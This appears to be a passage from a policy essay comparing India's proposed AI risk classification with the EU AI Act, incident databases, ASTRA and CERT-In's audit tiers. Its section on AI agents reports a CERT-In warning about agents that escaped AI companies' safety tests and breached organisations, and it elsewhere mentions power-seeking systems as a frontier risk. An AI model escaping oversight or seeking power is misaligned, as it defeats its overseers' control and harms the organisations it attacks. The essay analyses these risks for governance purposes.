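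The European Union exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before that date from the new duties, unless their developers significantly change the design. If the Bengaluru company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to private banks without meeting the duties. A rival that launches the same program two months later has to meet all of them, though the risk is the same.

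### How the EU uses evidence of harm

The EU can revise the risk levels it has set. Article 7 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission add uses to Annex III if they fall within one of the eight areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already there. To judge that risk, the Commission must consider, among other factors, how far a system has already caused harm, how widely it is likely to be used and how vulnerable the people affected are. The EU therefore also takes recorded harm into account, but the Commission can add a use before any harm has been recorded.

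The limit to the eight areas could exclude systems that worry the Committee, such as recommendation engines that keep children watching. Social media feeds are in none of the areas, so the Commission could not make them high-risk without new legislation, no matter how many incidents it collected.

The EU also plans to collect incident reports. Under Article 73 of the EU's Act, developers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident to the authorities as soon as they establish that the system caused it or probably did, and normally no later than 15 days after they learn of it. Serious incidents include deaths, grave damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty as an early warning system that should help authorities spot harmful patterns. India's proposed incidents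 database has a similar purpose, but the EU makes reporting compulsory for developers. More people would be able to report to India's database, including those the developer has harmed, so it could catch cases that a developer misses or prefers to call minor.

Neither mechanism has had much chance to work. Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, it is hard to see who would have to report, and Article 7 has to wait as well.

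The clearest case of the EU changing a risk level after harm appeared is its ban on "nudification" apps, which make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The Omnibus added the ban to Article 5 in July 2026, two years after the original Act was adopted, along with a ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December. Lawmakers cited the widespread use of these systems and the harm they do, especially to women and children. The Commission cannot extend Article 5 by itself, so the change needed a vote of the European Parliament and the agreement of the member states.

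This looks like the method the Committee recommends, and the harm is the one it treats as most urgent. But the ban also covers apps that have not yet hurt anyone. The European Union forbids the sale of a general image generator if users could foreseeably and repeatedly make such pictures with it and the developer has not taken reasonable precautions. The developer of a new generator therefore has to consider that misuse before release.

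## Where the two views part, and the evidence so far

The two approaches overlap in practice. The EU added a ban after nudification apps harmed people, and the Committee wants some safeguards in place before anything goes wrong. Their supporters still disagree about whether incident reports can provide enough evidence, what to do about harms that leave little or no record, and whether a risk classification needs legal force.

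In January 2026 the office of the Principal Scientific Adviser was still recommending a national database of AI incidents, according to Askwiki's *Top Scientific Advisor Urges Govt To Build A National AI Risk Registry* (2026). The government's February explainer still listed the classification framework as future work. Neither document shows whether the framework or the database existed by December 2026. CERT-In issued a scheme with four risk tiers in November, but it is for security audits and is not the framework the Committee proposed.

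### Whether reports can supply enough evidence

A 5G network can use AI to aim its radio signal at the people using it. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2026) describes how this could go wrong without anyone noticing. Engineers train the model mostly on data from users along one diagonal path through an area, then test it on data with the same skew. The model passes, but people elsewhere in the area get a worse connection. They will probably blame the phone or the building, and the operator's test results give it no reason to suspect the model.

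In this example, nobody has broken into the network and no personal data has leaked. Agarwal and Nene found that the Telecommunications Act, CERT-In's rules and the data protection act focus on cyberattacks and data breaches. None of them deals properly with a model that is biased or slowly gets worse. Agarwal works for the Department of Telecommunications, though the paper gives personal views.

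Operators also have reasons not to report the failures they do notice, such as commercial secrecy and their reputation. Disclosing that a spam filter blocks genuine messages, for example, would embarrass the operator and could help its rivals. Existing public databases do little to fill the gap, since their entries lack the technical detail a telecom engineer would need.

Agarwal and Nene want the government to make operators report high-risk AI failures, in a standard format, to an existing public body. They would require this through telecom regulation instead of waiting for a general AI law. The telecom regulator later released draft guidelines on the wider subject of responsible AI use in telecommunications, on 30 October 2026, according to Rai (2026) in *TRAI & AI*.

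*What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work* (Malhotra, 2025) goes further and calls for reporting to be mandatory, transparent and open to the public. The Committee would presumably reply that firms are more candid when they can report in confidence and without fear of penalties. Both sides have a point, and anonymised publication, which Agarwal and Nene favour, would partly address the concerns of each. But a duty to report helps only when somebody knows there is something to report, and the 5G operator does not know.

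CERT-In's recent experience suggests that this problem is common. In October 2026 it said that most of the companies targeted by certain AI models and agents did not know their networks had been breached, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026). Cybersecurity reporting has been compulsory in India for years, but a company that hasn't noticed a breach can't report it within the six-hour deadline.

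The existing records also lean heavily towards harms that victims can see. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases from around the world, and its numbering has passed 1,740. Its page *General public of India* links to about a dozen cases, most of which involve deepfakes or cloned voices. In one, a woman in Bengaluru reportedly lost ₹3.75 crore (about $425,000) to an investment scam that used a fake video of a spiritual leader.

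That page covers only one label and not every Indian case, so the low number alone is weak evidence. The mix of cases is more informative. People who lose money to a fake video usually find out, while most people turned down by a biased model don't. If India based its first classification on a record like this one, deepfake fraud would rank near the top and lending software near the bottom, regardless of which did more damage.

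The Committee's timetable makes the shortage of evidence more pressing. The action plan in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* makes the classification framework a short-term task but expects an operating incidents database only in the medium term. The first version of the framework therefore has to rely on something other than the database, so the Committee's method cannot start as the Committee describes. This order may be justified, since Raju and Ravindran argue that the lack of a standard risk classification itself makes incident reporting unclear and inefficient, and a provisional scheme may therefore have to come first.

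### What ASTRA can add

A first version could draw on ASTRA, a database of AI risks in India that researchers at Ashoka University built with colleagues elsewhere. Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues (2026) argue in *ASTRA*, as the Committee does, that India has documented too few AI harms and that foreign lists miss much of what matters there. For example, many Indians use initials to hide a surname that would reveal their caste, but a privacy rule written elsewhere would not treat those initials as sensitive.

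The team presented its method at India's AI summit in February 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Building Trustworthy AI Foundations and Practical Pathways* (2026), an automated summary of the session, the researchers gathered sources, built a taxonomy up from particular risks, and then validated and published it. The taxonomy lists 37 types of risk. Each entry records whether the risk appears in development, deployment or use, whether anyone intends the harm, and whether the risk is "social" or "frontier".

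Social risks are ones that people can already observe. A model trained in English may serve Hindi speakers badly, or a farming app may fail where the connection is poor. Frontier risks, such as a system that seeks power for itself, are harder to observe. ASTRA thus covers dangers with no recorded cases in India, which a count of incidents would miss.

Aggarwal and colleagues concede that the likelihood of a harm is usually unknown. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but AI failures are often rare or new. The researchers would therefore assess severity even where probability "remains elusive".

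That is reasonable, but a ranking by severity alone can mislead. Suppose one fault in a lending model costs 100,000 borrowers ₹1,000 each, while another costs five borrowers ₹1 million each. The second fault is far worse for each victim, but the first does 20 times as much damage in total, ₹100 million against ₹5 million. To see this, a regulator needs to know how often each fault occurs. Incident reports, combined with a count of all decisions, could eventually help. The ASTRA team also hopes to base its probability estimates on evidence later.

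For now, tests may be more useful evidence than incident records. Aggarwal and colleagues cite *DECASTE*, a 2025 study that found language models reproduce caste stereotypes, and earlier work in which lending models widened gender gaps even after their developers had removed gender from the data. A researcher can run such tests before a bank has refused anyone a loan. The results would give a bank good reason to check its own model, though they wouldn't show that the model discriminates. They are also a much better basis for ranking lending software than an empty incident file.

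ASTRA's first version covers only education and lending. The database does not yet include the kind of welfare failure that deprived families in Telangana of food, although Aggarwal and colleagues consider wrongly targeted benefits one of the salient Indian risks. They expect to add other sectors, starting with agriculture.

### Harms with little or no record

Malhotra, a researcher at the Digital Futures Lab in Goa, objects that the Committee's view of risk is too narrow. Malhotra would also count lost jobs, environmental damage, weaker democratic oversight, and cultural and psychological harm. If risk governance leaves these out, Malhotra argues, it will miss harm that people actually suffer.

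The Committee's side has a fair answer on jobs. Mohanty and Sahu had already argued that retraining was a better remedy than regulation, and the government seems to agree. Aryan (2026) reports in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that the AI Governance and Economic Group, a government body that was new in April 2026, plans to consult on which kinds of job AI will affect. That puts job losses under economic policy rather than in the risk classification.

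Aggarwal and colleagues give a more general reason for drawing the line there. As a rule of thumb, they count something as an AI safety risk if a new version of the system could conceivably reduce it. They leave out labour disruption, digital addiction and the weakening of people's own thinking, although they rank some of these among the most serious threats from AI.

The rule makes sense for jobs. If 200 firms each replace three clerks with AI, 600 people are out of work, but no program has malfunctioned, and moving a program to a higher tier would not bring the jobs back. The EU's tiers don't help either, because Annex III covers software that selects or evaluates workers, not software that replaces them. Environmental damage is similar, since a regulator would learn more about it from electricity and water meters than from incident reports. These are reasons to measure such harms separately,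 but Malhotra could fairly reply that the Guidelines don't say who should do it.

The rule works less well for psychological harm. A developer can redesign a chatbot that encourages dependence or a feed that keeps children awake, so by the researchers' own test at least some digital addiction should count. The Committee raised this problem when it wrote about children and recommendation engines, but did not include it in the six categories.

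A more basic omission is that the Committee's list has no obvious category for an AI system that is simply wrong. In one of Malhotra's Indian examples, ChatGPT reportedly mistook the anxiety attack of a 14-year-old in New Delhi for a gastric infection. The AI Incident Database has a similar entry from Hyderabad, where a kidney transplant patient reportedly stopped taking prescribed medicines on a chatbot's suggestion and lost the graft. Neither case involved malicious use, discrimination or national security, and bad medical advice is hard to fit under transparency or "loss of control".

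Raju and Ravindran's taxonomy does have one, under lack of capability or robustness, so the omission is easy to repair. The omission also supports relying on recorded harm, because a handful of real cases is enough to reveal a gap in a list that experts drew up from the literature.

### AI agents

Loss of control was the category with the least evidence when the Committee wrote. Less than a year later, on 15 October 2026, CERT-In warned Indian organisations about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026), the warning followed incidents abroad and described two kinds of attacker: agents run by criminals and agents that had escaped from AI companies' own safety tests.

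People who favour acting on evidence of harm can say that their approach worked. A risk that had looked speculative produced real cases, and an Indian agency responded under its existing powers, without needing a new statute. CERT-In also found that both kinds of agent exploited old, well-known security gaps, so the immediate remedy was ordinary cybersecurity that organisations should have had anyway.

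But the evidence came from other countries. Under a classification limited to Indian incidents, the danger might have counted as hypothetical until an Indian company was hit, and perhaps for longer, given how many victims noticed nothing. The Committee doesn't exclude foreign evidence, but its framework gives that evidence no clear role.

A list of high-risk uses would not have covered an agent that escapes from a test much better. The EU's Annex III classifies systems by purpose, and such an agent has not yet been sold for one. The EU's separate rules for the most capable general models fit this risk better because they depend on what a model can do. To cover it, India would need to classify systems by capability and autonomy as well as use.

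Critics have also accused India of pushing safety aside at its February summit. Ravindran rejects this, and the Carnegie Endowment notes in its summary of an interview that more than 60% of the summit's events and discussions dealt with safety, trust or cross-border collaboration. That heading is broad enough to include both a session on caste bias and one on runaway agents, so the figure doesn't show how much attention loss of control received.

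### Whether a classification needs legal force

The Committee relied on voluntary measures and existing law, although the minister later spoke as if the Guidelines themselves restricted high-risk AI. Malhotra doubts that voluntary measures are enough and cites a 2024 review of AI companies' pledges to the White House. The companies had made progress on technical matters such as watermarking and adversarial testing, but had done badly on consumer protection and on the use of personal data without consent.

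Malhotra also thinks that voluntary commitments need competition to work, since a firm has less to fear from a bad reputation if its customers have nowhere else to go. India's competition authority has found a few large companies dominant at several levels of the AI industry. But Malhotra credits the Committee with leaving room for binding duties later. They disagree largely about whether those duties would come in time.

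CERT-In acted first, issuing guidelines on security audits of AI on 4 November 2026. Organisations in any sector must classify every AI system they have as low, moderate, high or critical risk. Aryan (2026), in *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms*, lists the criteria as the severity of a security incident, how autonomously the system makes decisions, the sensitivity, scale and exposure of the data, and whether the organisation could reverse the damage or recover the data. The risk level appears to determine how deep, frequent and independent the audit must be, and how much documentation, monitoring and human oversight the system needs.

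Some duties apply at every level. Organisations must report AI-related security incidents within six hours and keep logs for 180 days. They must be able to trace training data, prompts and changes to the system. Audits should cover nine areas, including bias and fairness, explainability and data quality.

This is a scheme of risk tiers set in advance. An organisation can judge a system's autonomy and the sensitivity of its data when it installs the system, without any reports of harm. Severity needs more interpretation, but it must mean the severity of a possible incident, because otherwise nobody could classify a new system. India therefore has a general set of tiers that does not depend on the incidents database, issued by an agency of the same ministry that published the Guidelines.

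The scheme is still a poor substitute for the Committee's framework. For example, the program from Bengaluru that the bank in Mumbai uses to rank job applicants holds sensitive personal data, which should raise its tier. If recruiters make the final decision, its limited autonomy may lower the tier again. The auditor should examine bias, and might find that the program marks down women with career breaks. But a woman who misses out on a job this way has not suffered a security incident, so the six-hour rule would not apply, and the criteria do not include how many applicants the program has wrongly rejected.

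The legal force of the scheme is also doubtful. CERT-In does not say under which provision it issued the guidelines, when they apply or what happens to organisations that ignore them, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026). By contrast, CERT-In's earlier *Comprehensive Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines* (2025) cite section 70B of the Information Technology Act, as do the 2022 directions that introduced the six-hour and 180-day rules. Those two duties are binding where the 2022 directions already cover the incident or the system, but it is much less certain whether anyone can enforce the four tiers.

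Hindustan Times also reports that small firms and startups get no exemption or lighter standard for high-risk and critical systems. This conflicts with the Committee's wish to spare a young industry heavy compliance costs, and the ASTRA researchers had warned that expensive audits could stifle startups and public agencies that do useful work. But a critical system can do the same damage to patients or borrowers whether a startup or a large company built it.

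The government has meanwhile moved closer to legislation. In April 2026 unnamed senior officials said that the AI Governance and Economic Group would probably push for a single legal framework for AI companies, including developers of language models and chatbots. Aryan reported that the framework would apply to every company offering AI in India, set limits on products and include regulatory sandboxes. This plan and the IT secretary's remark in July are only statements of intent. Narayanan, Gupta and Sakarya (2026) write in the legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* that India still has no comprehensive AI statute.

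Parliament could legislate without copying the EU's list. It could require firms to report serious incidents and require a regulator to review a system's tier once reports reached a certain number, which would give the Committee's own method legal force. But lawmakers would have to decide where to draw the boundaries that officials described in April before any company crossed them, using whatever evidence they had by then.
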